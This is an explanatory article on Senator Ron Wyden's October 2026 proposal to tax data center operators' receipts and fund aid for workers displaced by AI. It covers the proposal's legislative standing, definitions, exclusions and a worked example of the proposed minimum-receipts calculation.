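# Senator Wyden's October 2026 plan to tax data centers and fund aid for workers displaced by AI

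## What Wyden released and where it stands in Congress

In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a federal tax on companies that run data centers, the large computing facilities behind cloud services and artificial intelligence. His plan would also end several federal tax breaks for data centers and strengthen unemployment benefits, with extra help for workers displaced by AI. Wyden is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax law.

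Wyden published the plan on October 23 as two drafts. The data center tax package would create the new tax and remove the tax breaks. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (the "worker bill") would expand unemployment insurance and set up Transition Wages, which are payments to displaced workers while they study or retrain. The drafts are legally independent, so Congress could enact either one without the other.

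The worker bill and the tax package also have different backers. The Senate Finance Committee's press release, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), lists three co-sponsors for the worker bill: Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer of New York, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. The National Employment Law Project, the Economic Security Project and Employ America also endorsed it. The release names only Wyden as a backer of the tax package. The other three senators do not necessarily object to it, but Schumer has so far put his name only to the spending. In May, Warren floated a different way to raise money from the industry, a tax on the energy data centers consume, according to the NOTUS article *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*.

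### Data centers and the companies around them

The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* (2025) describes data centers as industrial buildings full of computer servers that process large amounts of data. The servers run around the clock and need a lot of electricity and cooling. Some train and run AI models, while others store email, stream video or keep a bank's records.

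Several companies can have a stake in one data center. One might own the land and the shell, a second might install and run the equipment and sell the computing capacity, and a third, perhaps an AI developer, might buy that capacity. In other cases a single firm does all of this for itself. A legislator who wants to tax data centers therefore has to decide who owes the tax. In *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University lists operators, owners, investors and cloud providers as possible payers.

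Wyden's plan would tax the operator of a data center. The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff first explained this choice in a five-page paper of August 6, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (the "August white paper"). The paper generally defines the operator as the party that runs and maintains the facility and can sell its services. The operator is often also the owner, but when they are different parties, the operator would owe the tax.

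The largest data center operators, known as hyperscalers, are a handful of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that run data centers for their own products and for customers who rent computing. The Democratic staff expected hyperscalers to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026, and wrote that data center construction in the United States had quadrupled in four years. NOTUS reported that construction costs had risen by an estimated $130 billion in the past year.

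Those figures show the size of the industry, but they are a poor guide to what the tax would raise, because they measure company spending and the tax in the August white paper would apply to operators' revenue. Neither the white paper nor the October release includes an estimate of what the tax would raise.

The August tax is an excise tax because it singles out one activity, as federal taxes on gasoline and airline tickets do. It is also a gross receipts tax because the rate applies to everything the business takes in, with no deduction for costs. An ordinary corporate income tax applies only to what is left after costs.

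The difference matters most to firms with thin margins. Suppose two operators each take in $100 million in a year, but one spends $60 million and the other $98 million. At an illustrative rate of 2 percent, each would owe $2 million, which is 5 percent of the first operator's profit and all of the second's.

### From the August white paper to the October draft

Wyden's staff wrote the August white paper as an incomplete outline. It proposed a tax at a "low single-digit rate" and an end to three tax breaks for new data centers. The first was 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in its first year of use. The second was capital gains relief for investors in opportunity zones, which are designated, usually low-income areas. The third was for real estate investment trusts (REITs), property companies that generally pay no corporate tax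 on income they distribute to shareholders. Rent they collect from new data centers would no longer get that treatment. The staff asked for comments by August 31 and promised draft legislation in the fall.

The plan drew immediate objections. On August 7, the real estate industry newsletter Roundtable Weekly objected in *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) that the plan would effectively stop investors from using REITs to invest in new data centers. From the other side, Mitch Jones of the advocacy group Food & Water Action told NOTUS that new taxes alone would be "completely inadequate" to address the environmental and energy concerns behind most local opposition.

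Democrats also hoped to turn the growing opposition to data center construction into an issue for the November midterms, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). NOTUS counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic plans at the time, including a complete halt to construction, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez favored. Wyden's staff, by contrast, wrote that their taxes would not end data center development.

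The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) filed its comments on the day of the deadline and applauded Wyden's leadership in holding the industry accountable. The release for the October draft listed a tax break that had not been listed in August, the research and development tax credit. Wyden's staff had left room for such an addition, writing in the white paper that other investment incentives might no longer be necessary either.

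The table compares the August white paper with the committee's October 23 announcement of the tax package.

| | August white paper | October 23 release |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Five-page outline, open for comment | Draft legislative text with a technical summary |
| New tax | Gross receipts tax on operators at a "low single-digit rate" | Excise tax on operators; the release gives no rate |
| Bonus depreciation | Ends for new data centers | Ends for data centers |
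| Opportunity zone benefits | End for new data centers | End for data centers |
| REIT treatment of data center rents | Ends for new data centers | Not mentioned |
| Research and development credit | Not mentioned | Ends for data centers |
| Use of the money | Open question; Wyden's priority is people whom AI harms | "to Fund Worker Assistance" |
| Help for workers | No specific program | Separate worker bill |

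The two clearest changes are to the research credit and the stated purpose of the money. In August, Wyden's office had not decided where the revenue would go. By October, the heading of the release tied the excise tax to worker assistance, and a detailed bill for workers came out the same day. But the heading does not bind Congress, and none of the worker bill's five titles includes a data center tax.

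The REIT row is harder to interpret. The Senate Finance Committee introduced its October list of tax breaks with "such as", so a break missing from the list could still be in the draft. The rate and the detailed thresholds and exemptions in the August white paper could also still be in the draft. They show what Wyden's staff had in mind in the summer, and the October release neither repeats nor withdraws them.

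### Legal standing in December 2026

Neither text had been formally introduced as a bill when Wyden released it. The tax package is a discussion draft, which is legislative language that a member publishes for comment before filing it. Two news articles nonetheless described the worker bill as introduced: Newsweek's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), which said Senate Democrats had "introduced legislation", and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

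The committee called the text of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) a draft in its own release, and the spaces for the bill number, date and committee are blank. The confusion is understandable because the text opens with the standard formula that Wyden and his co-sponsors "introduced the following bill". It is unclear whether the senators filed either draft in the six weeks after the release.

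Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, formally introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) on July 21. The bill would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers and make operators report their electricity and water use. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that has criticized both senators' ideas, treats Warner's bill and Wyden's August plan as two versions of the same effort to restrict that deduction.

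Filing a bill would do little to advance Wyden's plan in the current Congress. As ranking member, he directs the committee's Democratic staff and can publish drafts, question witnesses and offer amendments to bills the committee considers. But the Republican chair decides which bills the committee takes up, and the Republican majority leader largely decides which ones reach the Senate floor.

Wyden ran into this limit in November. During debate on a bipartisan permitting bill, Senate Republicans blocked a vote on his amendment to ban data centers on public lands, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026). The Senate later passed the bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which has its own data center provisions, as Vincent described in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (2026). So the Senate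 will legislate on data centers when both parties agree on the terms, but they are far apart on Wyden's. Republicans have warned that slowing construction would give China an advantage in AI.

The tax package also faces a constitutional obstacle, because bills for raising revenue must start in the House of Representatives, although the Senate may amend them. Wyden could file his package in the Senate as a statement of policy, but the tax could become law only as part of a bill that the House had passed first. In practice, either a House member would have to sponsor a matching bill, or senators would have to attach the text to another House tax bill. The House interprets the rule broadly to cover measures that raise or cut taxes. The rule could also affect the worker bill, because its last title changes how unemployment benefits count toward the earned income tax credit, a credit for low-paid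 workers.

Part of Wyden's plan could move through an existing House bill. On September 17 the Democrats Kristen McDonald Rivet, Don Davis and Chris Pappas introduced the Reverse Big Ugly Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act. Pappas described it in *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026) as a way to rein in tax giveaways for data center development. The bill overlaps with the part of Wyden's package that ends tax breaks, but its sponsors are in the House minority and have no more control over the calendar there than Wyden has in the Senate.

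Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Budget reconciliation is the main way to avoid that requirement. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution instructing committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts, and the resulting bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Republicans used this procedure for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed on May 22, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). That law extended the bonus depreciation that Wyden now wants to deny to data centers, and a later majority could also use reconciliation to narrow that tax break.

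An excise tax would suit reconciliation well because its main effect is to raise money, but parts of the worker bill might not. Senate rules let any member challenge a provision whose budget effect is merely incidental to another purpose, and senators could challenge the bill's new standards for state unemployment programs on that ground. Federal money for extended benefits would be easier to defend.

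Reconciliation is difficult even for a party with a simple majority. A speaker quoted in the August 10 tax newsletter of the accounting firm EY (2026) said that a majority needs 50 votes to take up the bill, 50 to defeat each germane amendment and 50 to pass it. A minority cannot use reconciliation, because the majority writes the budget resolution.

The elections of November 3, 2026 did not change who runs Congress for the rest of the year, because the winners do not take their seats until January 3, 2027. Two weeks after the election, Republicans were still deciding which Senate amendments got a vote. Any bill that has not become law dies when the old Congress ends in January, so if Wyden and his co-sponsors have filed either draft by then, they will have to file it again. The new balance of seats will determine who chairs the tax committees, and those chairs will decide whether either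 draft gets a hearing.

Donald Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, can veto a reconciliation bill like any other, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. On November 20 he announced his own plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad (Deutscher, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, 2026). But his tax would reward companies for building in the United States, where Wyden's tax would apply.

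## Which data centers and companies would be taxed

A company would owe the excise tax if it operates a facility that qualifies as a data center and no exclusion covers that facility. Wyden's staff outlined the details below in August. The Senate Finance Committee's October release confirms only that operators would pay.

### What counts as a data center

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff took their definition of a data center from a section of federal energy law titled *Energy efficiency for data center buildings* (42 USC 17112). It defines a data center as any site that mainly houses electronics for processing, storing and sending digital data, and that uses environmental control equipment, such as air conditioning, to keep the electronics working. The site can be a stand-alone building or part of a larger one.

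Congress wrote that definition in 2007 for a voluntary program to inform companies about saving energy. Its breadth caused no problems there because nobody owed anything and officials could choose which types of data center to cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes data centers ranging from closets to groups of buildings. A tax based on the definition alone would cover even a law firm's air-conditioned server closet. In 2023, 74 percent of the country's servers were in whole-building data centers and the rest were in smaller spaces. Wyden's staff acknowledged that the definition was broad and planned exclusions to narrow it.

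The definition does not require a data center to handle AI work, so a building full of servers for email or payroll would qualify. The August white paper has no such requirement either, although Nextgov reported that month that the tax would apply to data centers that mainly handle AI work. That condition would make the tax much narrower. In 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that AI used only 10 to 20 percent of data center energy, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the share has probably grown since. A cryptocurrency mine would probably qualify too, since it is a cooled building full of computers, but the staff did not mention mining.

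Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, by contrast, covers only "AI data centers". According to Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a facility qualifies if at least 20 percent of its use is for developing or operating AI. They object that the bill does not specify how to measure that share. A company could count electricity, chips or hours of computing and get different answers, and the mix of work on rented servers can change from day to day. Wyden's staff avoided this problem, but their tax would also apply to a lot of computing unrelated to the job losses Wyden wants the money to address.

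The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), which operators have owed since July, defines a data center by its "primary services", which are centralizing the storage, management and processing of digital data. The federal definition depends on what a facility contains. A telecommunications switching building could therefore meet the federal definition, because it is full of electronics that process, store and transmit data, but not Virginia's, because its main service is carrying traffic.

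### The exclusions

The Democratic staff would deal with the switching building by excluding internet infrastructure, but Lautz and colleagues point out that the staff did not define that term. It presumably covers the places where networks connect and exchange traffic. Edge data centers are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service describes them as smaller sites that cloud companies put close to users to reduce delays and deliver content faster. A site that stores copies of popular videos near viewers is arguably part of the internet's delivery network, but the same servers could also run a customer's software or answer AI queries. A cloud company would have reason to classify as many of these sites as possible as infrastructure.

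The tax would exclude a corporate IT department only if the department is small, the business owns it directly to serve its own workforce, and the business does not sell AI services, cloud computing or anything comparable. A manufacturer with a room of servers for payroll and email would qualify for the exclusion. A bank might not, because the servers that run its employees' software may also run its customers' banking app. A company that keeps its own servers in rented space might fail the ownership condition, depending on whether it has to own the room or only the machines.

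The condition about selling AI or cloud services applies to the whole business, so a software company with one AI product could lose the exclusion for the servers behind its office email. It might move the AI product into a subsidiary to keep the exclusion, which would work unless the law treats a corporate group as a single business. The staff did not address whether it would.

A company that lost this exclusion would often still owe no tax, though, because the tax applies to receipts and a data center that serves only its owner's employees has none. Wyden's staff would assign such a site a minimum level of receipts only if its owner or main user is one of the largest in the industry, so for other companies the exclusion would mostly save paperwork.

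Small local operators would be exempt as long as they do not sell data center services to a hyperscaler. The staff did not define "small" or "local". Public Citizen asked for a definition of "small" and suggested a threshold of 20 megawatts of power, which it described as the federal energy regulator's definition of a large electricity user. Industry analysts generally reserve the word "hyperscale" for sites above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 homes need. A power threshold would still have to specify whether it applies to each site or to the whole company. A company with thirty 5-megawatt sites would be under 20 megawatts at each site but have 150 megawatts overall.

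Public Citizen also feared that hyperscalers would use the exclusion for their own small sites, and proposed that operators register such sites with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The staff's wording offers some protection because it limits the exclusion to small operators, so a hyperscaler's small site would not qualify. A hyperscaler might still benefit through a small company it controls.

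The ban on hyperscaler customers would create an abrupt cutoff. Suppose a local operator takes in $10 million a year, and a hyperscaler offers another $500,000 to rent spare servers. If that contract ended the operator's exclusion from the tax, the operator would owe tax on all $10.5 million. At an illustrative rate of 2 percent, the bill would be $210,000, or 42 percent of the new revenue. The operator might decline the contract or sell to the hyperscaler through an intermediary. Lawmakers could soften the cutoff by taxing only the revenue from the hyperscaler or by ignoring small contracts.

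### Who would owe the tax

If no exclusion applies, the data center's operator pays the tax. The operator is generally the party that runs the site and can sell its services. The Democratic staff did not adopt the U.S. Code's definition of an operator, which includes anyone who builds a data center or buys data center services, and so would cover almost every business that rents cloud storage.

A hyperscaler that owns and runs its own site is clearly the operator, but the tax it owes is hard to calculate. When it runs its own AI service on its own servers, nobody pays separately for the computing, so there is no sale to tax. The staff proposed the minimum level of receipts largely for this situation.

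A landlord that leases out a building without servers would owe nothing if the tenant installs the equipment, runs the site and sells the computing, because the tenant would be the operator. Public Citizen urged the committee to consider taxing owners as well, including private equity firms that invest in data centers but do not run them. A separate proposal in the August white paper would affect some landlords by ending the favorable REIT treatment of rent from new data centers.

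Many landlords provide more than an empty building. In a colocation center, customers rent space, equipment or services in a building another company owns and runs. The landlord might supply power, cooling and security, while each customer brings its own servers and sells computing to its own clients. Both could arguably be the operator. The definition of a data center makes this harder to resolve because it can cover a facility inside a larger structure, so one customer's locked room of servers might qualify as a separate data center. If both the landlord and the customer were operators, the tax would apply to the rent and again to the computing the customer sells.

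Specialist AI cloud companies, or "neo-clouds", often rent their space. One that leases a whole building, fills it with AI chips and sells the computing would be the operator and owe tax on everything its customers pay, with no deduction for the rent or the chips. In a shared building, the terms of the lease could decide who owes the tax. The staff wrote that unless the owner both runs the site and sells its services, the party "operating it" is liable, which suggests that running the site matters more than selling the computing.

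Suppose a neo-cloud pays $20 million a year in rent and sells $200 million of computing. At 2 percent, the tax would be $4 million if the neo-cloud is the operator and $400,000 if the landlord is. This difference could lead the two companies to try to rewrite the lease so that the landlord is responsible for operation and maintenance. To prevent this, the law would need to define "operation" by who controls the servers, or tax whoever sells the computing.

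A developer may also build a site for a single customer. The Democratic staff described a hyperscaler that guarantees, before construction, that it will lease all of a site's servers and storage for many years. The developer would generally owe the tax if it runs the site, even though the hyperscaler uses all of the computing, but the hyperscaler would owe it if it runs the site itself. The guarantee mainly affects the amount of tax, because the staff would apply the minimum level of receipts when one of the largest companies uses financing or guarantees to get what amounts to control without owning the site. They did not write that the hyperscaler would then become the taxpayer.

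Lautz and colleagues warn that this rule could apply broadly to anyone with a complex financial arrangement with a data center. The staff's wording is narrower and covers only the largest companies and only arrangements that amount to control. But control is a matter of degree, and a customer that has leased every server in a data center for fifteen years has considerable control.

### Relief for assets from before 2024

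The Democratic staff wrote that the current building boom took off by the end of 2023. For all but the largest companies, they proposed reducing the tax in proportion to the share of a data center's assets that were in service before 2024. They would measure that share by unadjusted basis, which is an asset's original cost before depreciation.

In the staff's example, a data center has $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025. The older assets are 20 percent of the total, so the tax falls by 20 percent. An operator that would otherwise owe $200,000 would owe $160,000.

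Using original cost matters because companies can deduct equipment quickly. Suppose the operator in the example deducted the full $4 million in 2025. Its new equipment would then have a value of zero for tax purposes. If the formula used depreciated values, the remaining value of the 2023 assets would count as the entire data center, and the operator would owe nothing.

The relief would fade as operators replace their servers. An operator that swapped all of its 2023 equipment for new machines would lose the full 20 percent. Buildings last much longer than servers, so operators with expensive older buildings would keep the relief longest. An operator could leave obsolete machines in place, or move them to a new site, to maintain their share of the total. The August white paper contains no rule against either tactic.

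Public Citizen warned that companies might expand existing sites to take advantage of the cutoff date. The formula partly prevents this because it counts assets one by one, so new equipment in an old building reduces the exempt share. But expanding an old site would still save tax, compared with building a separate one, whenever the new equipment earns more per dollar of cost than the old, as recent AI chips may well do. Suppose the $1 million of old assets brings in $500,000 a year and the $4 million of new assets brings in $4.5 million. If they were separate data centers, the old one would be exempt and the new one would owe tax on $4.5 million. If they were a single data center, 20 percent of the combined $5 million would be exempt, leaving $4 million to tax.

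It is also unclear how the relief would apply to rented space, because the staff referred to the assets in a data center without specifying who must own them. A neo-cloud might put $80 million of new servers in a building that cost its landlord $20 million in 2019. The neo-cloud's tax would fall by 20 percent if the building counts, but it would get no relief if only the operator's own assets count.

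The largest companies would get no relief in any case, so a hyperscaler would owe the full tax even on a data center it opened in 2015. The staff did not define the largest companies for this purpose. They suggested a threshold of $25 billion in data center assets for the minimum level of receipts, and they may have had the same companies in mind here. A hyperscaler might still benefit indirectly by renting capacity in older sites from smaller operators, because the staff did not tie an operator's relief to who its customers are.

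### Data centers abroad and in space

The tax in the August white paper would apply to data centers in the United States, including those owned by foreign companies. American companies would not owe it on their data centers abroad.

The Democratic staff left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve the U.S. market. They wrote that a rule should consider the U.S. lead in advanced data centers and the non-tax barriers that would keep companies from moving abroad, but they did not list those barriers. Distance is one for some services, because it slows responses to users, but it matters much less for training an AI model, when no user is waiting for an answer. Lautz and colleagues criticized the plan for leaving out foreign sites because they think the omission could push investment abroad.

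The staff were more definite about data centers in orbit. Nextgov reported that SpaceX and Blue Origin have proposed launching millions of them. Wyden's staff would tax any services they provide to U.S. customers. If an operator tried to avoid the tax by having its data center treated as a non-U.S. asset, a withholding tax would apply to payments from U.S. taxpayers. The customer generally deducts a withholding tax from its payment and sends it to the government, so the government does not have to collect from a company abroad. The staff did not propose a withholding rate, but at 2 percent, for example, a U.S. business with a $1 million bill for orbital computing would send $20,000 to the IRS and $980,000 to the operator.

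For data centers in space, the tax would therefore depend on where the customer is, while for those on the ground it would depend on where the servers are. An American company could buy computing from a site in Canada untaxed, until lawmakers decide how to treat foreign data centers, but the same purchase from orbit would be taxable. Lawmakers could also use withholding for foreign sites, since it does not require the servers to be in space.

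Withholding works best when the customers are businesses. The staff did not exempt individuals, but someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot that runs in orbit could hardly be expected to deduct 40 cents and send it to the IRS. A multinational company might also buy the computing through a foreign subsidiary, which may not count as a U.S. taxpayer. Public Citizen proposed that U.S. owners and operators register their orbital data centers, to stop them from falsely claiming that they have no U.S. customers. With a register, the IRS would know which companies to audit, but it would still need their sales records to work out the tax.

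## How the excise tax would be calculated

Most operators would pay a single rate on the data center's receipts for the year. For the largest companies and the sites that serve them, the August white paper adds a floor, which the Democratic staff called "deemed minimum gross receipts". This minimum would be calculated from the data center's costs, and the operator would owe tax on it whenever actual receipts were lower.

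The terms below come from the August white paper. The Senate Finance Committee gave no rate, start date, formula or threshold in its October 23 release, and Wyden may have changed any of these terms in the draft text.

### The rate and the start date

The staff named the levy the Data Center Public Investment excise tax and wanted a "low single-digit rate". That could mean 1 percent to perhaps 4 percent. On $1 billion of receipts, an operator would owe $10 million at 1 percent and $40 million at 4 percent, the rate Lautz and colleagues chose for their illustration. Even 1 percent would be almost four times the 0.26 percent Ohio charges under its general gross receipts tax. The examples below assume 2 percent.

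The August white paper does not give a start date for the tax. The relief for assets from before 2024 affects how much of a data center the tax covers, not when the tax begins. Customers often pay for computing in advance, so an operator that expected the tax to start in January could avoid the tax on a year's services by billing for them in December, unless the law assigned receipts to the year in which the operator provides the service.

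The staff did not set payment rules either. Businesses report most federal excise taxes quarterly and deposit the money more often. That schedule would fit this tax poorly because operators would compare their actual receipts with the minimum once a year, which they cannot do until the year ends. Congress could have operators pay on their actual receipts during the year and settle the difference afterward, or pay once a year, as companies do with the federal excise tax on stock buybacks.

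### Why actual receipts are a poor measure

A tax on receipts works well when an operator sells computing to unrelated customers, because each sale produces an invoice at a price both sides had reason to bargain over. Much of the industry does not work this way, and the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff described several arrangements in which invoices would be missing or misleading.

The simplest example is a company that runs its own AI service on its own servers and so never sells the computing itself. Its subscription revenue depends on the data center, but also on the AI model, the brand and the sales staff, so there is no obvious way to decide how much of it to attribute to the data center. Ramzanali lists taxes on data center receipts and on AI revenue as separate options, and such a company would have plenty of AI revenue but no data center receipts.

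An owner could also use part of a site for its own business and rent the rest to a competitor. The invoices would then cover only the rented part. Lawmakers could apply the market price for computing on those invoices to the owner's own use, but a large customer may have negotiated a discount or rented older equipment than the owner keeps for itself, and some companies design chips that they rent to no one. The staff chose to start from costs instead.

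Sales to an affiliate do produce invoices, but the seller may not care much about the price. A company can charge a wholly owned subsidiary almost nothing for computing, because the money it gives up stays within the corporate group. The incentive to underprice is weaker when the company owns only part of the buyer. Suppose an operator owns 60 percent of an AI developer and cuts its price by $10 million. At a 2 percent rate, the operator saves $200,000 in tax, but the developer's other shareholders get 40 percent of the benefit, or $4 million. The discount would make sense only if the developer repaid the operator in some other way, such as by selling the operator shares at a low price.

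A hyperscaler's guarantee that it will lease a whole site can reduce receipts without any discount, because lenders treat the developer as a safer borrower. If the developer borrows $5 billion and the guarantee lowers its interest rate from 9 to 6 percent, it saves $150 million a year and can charge that much less rent. The guarantee in effect replaces part of the rent, but its value doesn't appear on an invoice. At a 2 percent rate, the lower rent would reduce the tax by $3 million a year.

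The government would lose more if the hyperscaler ran the guaranteed site itself, because the hyperscaler would then be the operator but have no receipts, and the developer would owe nothing on its rent.

### How the minimum would work

The staff compared their floor to cost-plus transfer pricing. Transfer pricing rules set the prices a corporate group uses for tax purposes when one of its companies sells to another. Under the cost-plus method, the price is the seller's costs plus the markup an independent firm would earn on similar work. The staff would use the same idea to price computing that a company may never have sold.

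They listed three ingredients: a portion of the cost of the data center's assets, its annual expenses, and a profit markup. They did not write out a formula, but the comparison with cost-plus pricing suggests this one:

Deemed minimum = (asset portion × asset cost + annual expenses) × (1 + markup)

Tax = rate × the greater of actual receipts and the deemed minimum

The calculation starts with the "tangible and real assets", which would include servers, cooling equipment and the building, but not software or patents. Only a portion of their cost would count each year, because a company uses up a server over several years and a building over decades. The staff did not say how large that portion would be or whether it would vary by asset. If Congress followed ordinary tax depreciation, it could spread the cost of servers over 5 years and the building over 39, which would count about 20 percent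 of the servers' cost and 2.6 percent of the building's each year.

Counting a single flat portion of the purchase price each year would be simpler, but it would need an end date. At 15 percent a year, a server would add its full price to the minimum in a little under seven years. If the operator kept the server longer, the calculation would count money the company never spent. Congress could also use each year's actual depreciation deductions, but if a company had deducted the full cost of its equipment at once, the minimum would be very large in the first year and very small afterward.

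The next step is to add the year's running costs. The staff gave rent, wages and electricity as examples, so these costs could also include water, repairs, insurance and property tax. It is less clear whether interest counts. If it does, two identical sites would have different minimums when one owner borrowed and the other paid cash.

Including rent keeps companies from lowering the minimum by leasing what they would otherwise buy, but it could also count a building's cost twice. If a hyperscaler leases a building and fills it with its own servers, the rent already covers the landlord's costs, so a rule that counted every asset in the data center, whoever owns it, would count the building again.

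The last part of the calculation is a markup that "reflects the returns in the technology industry". Those returns could be measured against sales or against costs. A company that keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales has a profit margin of 30 percent but a markup over cost of about 43 percent, because it earns those 30 cents on 70 cents of spending. The markup would also depend on which companies were counted. Technology firms owe much of their profit to software and advertising, and a business that only rents out servers may earn far less. If Congress based the markup on the whole industry, the minimum could exceed what an independent operator would charge for the same computing.

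For each data center, the operator would then compare the minimum with its actual receipts and pay tax on whichever is greater. Suppose a company has two sites, each with a minimum of $200 million, and the first takes in $300 million while the second takes in $100 million. It would owe tax on $300 million for the first and $200 million for the second, or $500 million in all. If it could combine the sites, its receipts and its minimum would both be $400 million, so it would owe tax on $400 million and, at a 2 percent rate, save $2 million. Companies with neighboring buildings would therefore have a reason to call them one data center, and the August white paper has no rule on where one data center ends and another begins.

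A floor based on costs would also apply equally to a company that hides its receipts and one that has few. A new site may be half empty for a year, or the price of renting AI chips may fall below what the operator expected when it bought them. In either case the operator would still have its costs, so it would owe tax on money it never received.

### Who would be subject to the minimum

Most data centers would not need this calculation, because the staff would apply the minimum only to those connected to very large operators or customers. The staff gave a possible threshold for each.

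A "massive data center operator" could be any business whose data center assets have an unadjusted basis, or original cost, of more than $25 billion. The biggest hyperscalers would easily exceed that threshold. Lautz and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few of them will make $581 billion of capital investments in 2026, some of it for things other than data centers. A company that spent $100 billion a year on data centers would reach the threshold in three months. Because depreciation doesn't reduce unadjusted basis, a company could fall back below the threshold only by selling or retiring assets.

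The minimum would apply to every data center that such a company owns, leases or operates. The word "leases" could cover many sites that the company does not control. If a hyperscaler leased one room in a large colocation center, then under a literal reading the minimum would apply to the whole building, and the building's operator would have to do the calculation. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the minimum only to the space the hyperscaler leases.

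The suggested threshold for customers was $2 billion a year in spending on data center services. The staff called a customer that meets it a "major data center payor". An AI developer that rents all of its computing could qualify. The minimum would apply to any data center where such a customer uses more than half of the services, but the operator would still pay it.

The 50 percent test would be easy to avoid. Two AI developers that each spend billions could split a site evenly, and neither would use more than half. The result would also depend on how the law measures use. A customer that brings its own chips and pays only for space and power might account for 60 percent of a site's electricity but 45 percent of its revenue.

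Sites like that one show why the staff would want a minimum even when the customer and the operator are unrelated. The customer may pay a fair price that still covers only a small part of what the computing is worth, because the customer bought the expensive equipment itself. The minimum would correct for this only if it included the customer's chips. The staff referred to the cost of assets but didn't say whose. If the chips counted, an operator that sold only space and power could owe tax on billions of dollars of equipment that belongs to its customer.

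A company might also try to stay under either threshold by dividing its data centers among subsidiaries. For example, it could split $40 billion of data centers between two subsidiaries with $20 billion each. To prevent this, Congress would need to include one of tax law's standard rules that treat companies under common control as one business. It would also have to decide whether data centers abroad count toward the $25 billion threshold. Counting them would make more foreign companies subject to the minimum on their American sites.

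### Financing and guarantees

The staff's rule on financing and guarantees would extend the minimum to data centers that the largest companies control without owning. It would apply only if a company used the arrangement "to avoid technical ownership" and still had control. That motive would be difficult to prove, because companies also use guarantees to make borrowing cheaper, and a hyperscaler's emails might discuss interest rates but never this tax. Congress could remove the motive requirement and test only for control.

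Control would be easier to judge from the contracts. An examiner could check who decides what runs on the servers, who loses money if the site stands empty, and who gets the equipment when the lease ends. American accounting rules already use a similar test. A company must include another entity in its own financial statements if it directs that entity's most important activities and bears a significant share of its gains or losses. Borrowing that test would give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) an established standard, but companies have long experience designing deals that fall just short of it.

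The staff also left open whether a site that a company controls through a guarantee would count toward the $25 billion asset threshold. If such sites did not count, a company could finance most of its growth through guarantees and stay below the threshold. It might then also fall outside the financing rule, which covers only "the largest players".

### A worked example

In this example, a hyperscaler owns and runs a data center in the United States, uses most of the computing for its own AI service and rents the rest to outside customers. Every number is an assumption, including the rate, the asset portion and the markup, because the August white paper has no figure for any of them.

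The site cost $10 billion, of which $7 billion was for servers and $3 billion was for the building. The asset portion is 15 percent, close to the result of spreading the cost of the servers over 5 years and the cost of the building over 39. The site spends $150 million a year on electricity and $50 million on wages, and it pays no rent. The markup is 20 percent and the tax rate is 2 percent. Outside customers pay $500 million a year.

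| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asset portion | 15% of $10 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Annual expenses | $150 million + $50 million | $200 million |
| Total cost | $1.5 billion + $200 million | $1.7 billion |
| Markup | 20% of $1.7 billion | $340 million |
| Deemed minimum | $1.7 billion + $340 million | $2.04 billion |
| Actual receipts | Payments from outside customers | $500 million |
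| Taxable amount | The greater of the two | $2.04 billion |
| Tax | 2% of $2.04 billion | $40.8 million |

Without the minimum, the hyperscaler would owe 2 percent of $500 million, or $10 million. The minimum would roughly quadruple that amount. The relief for assets from before 2024 would not reduce the tax, because the largest companies do not qualify.

The size of the tax depends heavily on choices the staff left for later. The next table changes only the asset portion and the markup in the example.

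| Assumed asset portion | 10% markup | 20% markup | 40% markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $26.4 million | $28.8 million | $33.6 million |
| 15% | $37.4 million | $40.8 million | $47.6 million |
| 20% | $48.4 million | $52.8 million | $61.6 million |

The asset portion affects the tax more than the markup does. Doubling the portion from 10 to 20 percent raises the tax by 83 percent if the markup is 20 percent, while doubling the markup from 20 to 40 percent raises it by only 17 percent if the portion is 15 percent. Equipment and buildings make up so much of a data center's cost that running expenses have little effect on the tax. If the price of electricity doubled, the tax would rise by $3.6 million.

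The order of the steps also affects the tax. If Congress applied the markup to annual expenses but not to the asset portion, the minimum would be $1.74 billion and the tax $34.8 million.

Outside sales don't change the tax owed as long as actual receipts stay below $2.04 billion. The hyperscaler could rent out another $100 million of computing and still owe $40.8 million. But if it bought another $1 billion of servers, it would owe $3.6 million more each year. For a company in this position, what the staff described as a tax on receipts would work more like a tax on what it spends to build and run data centers.

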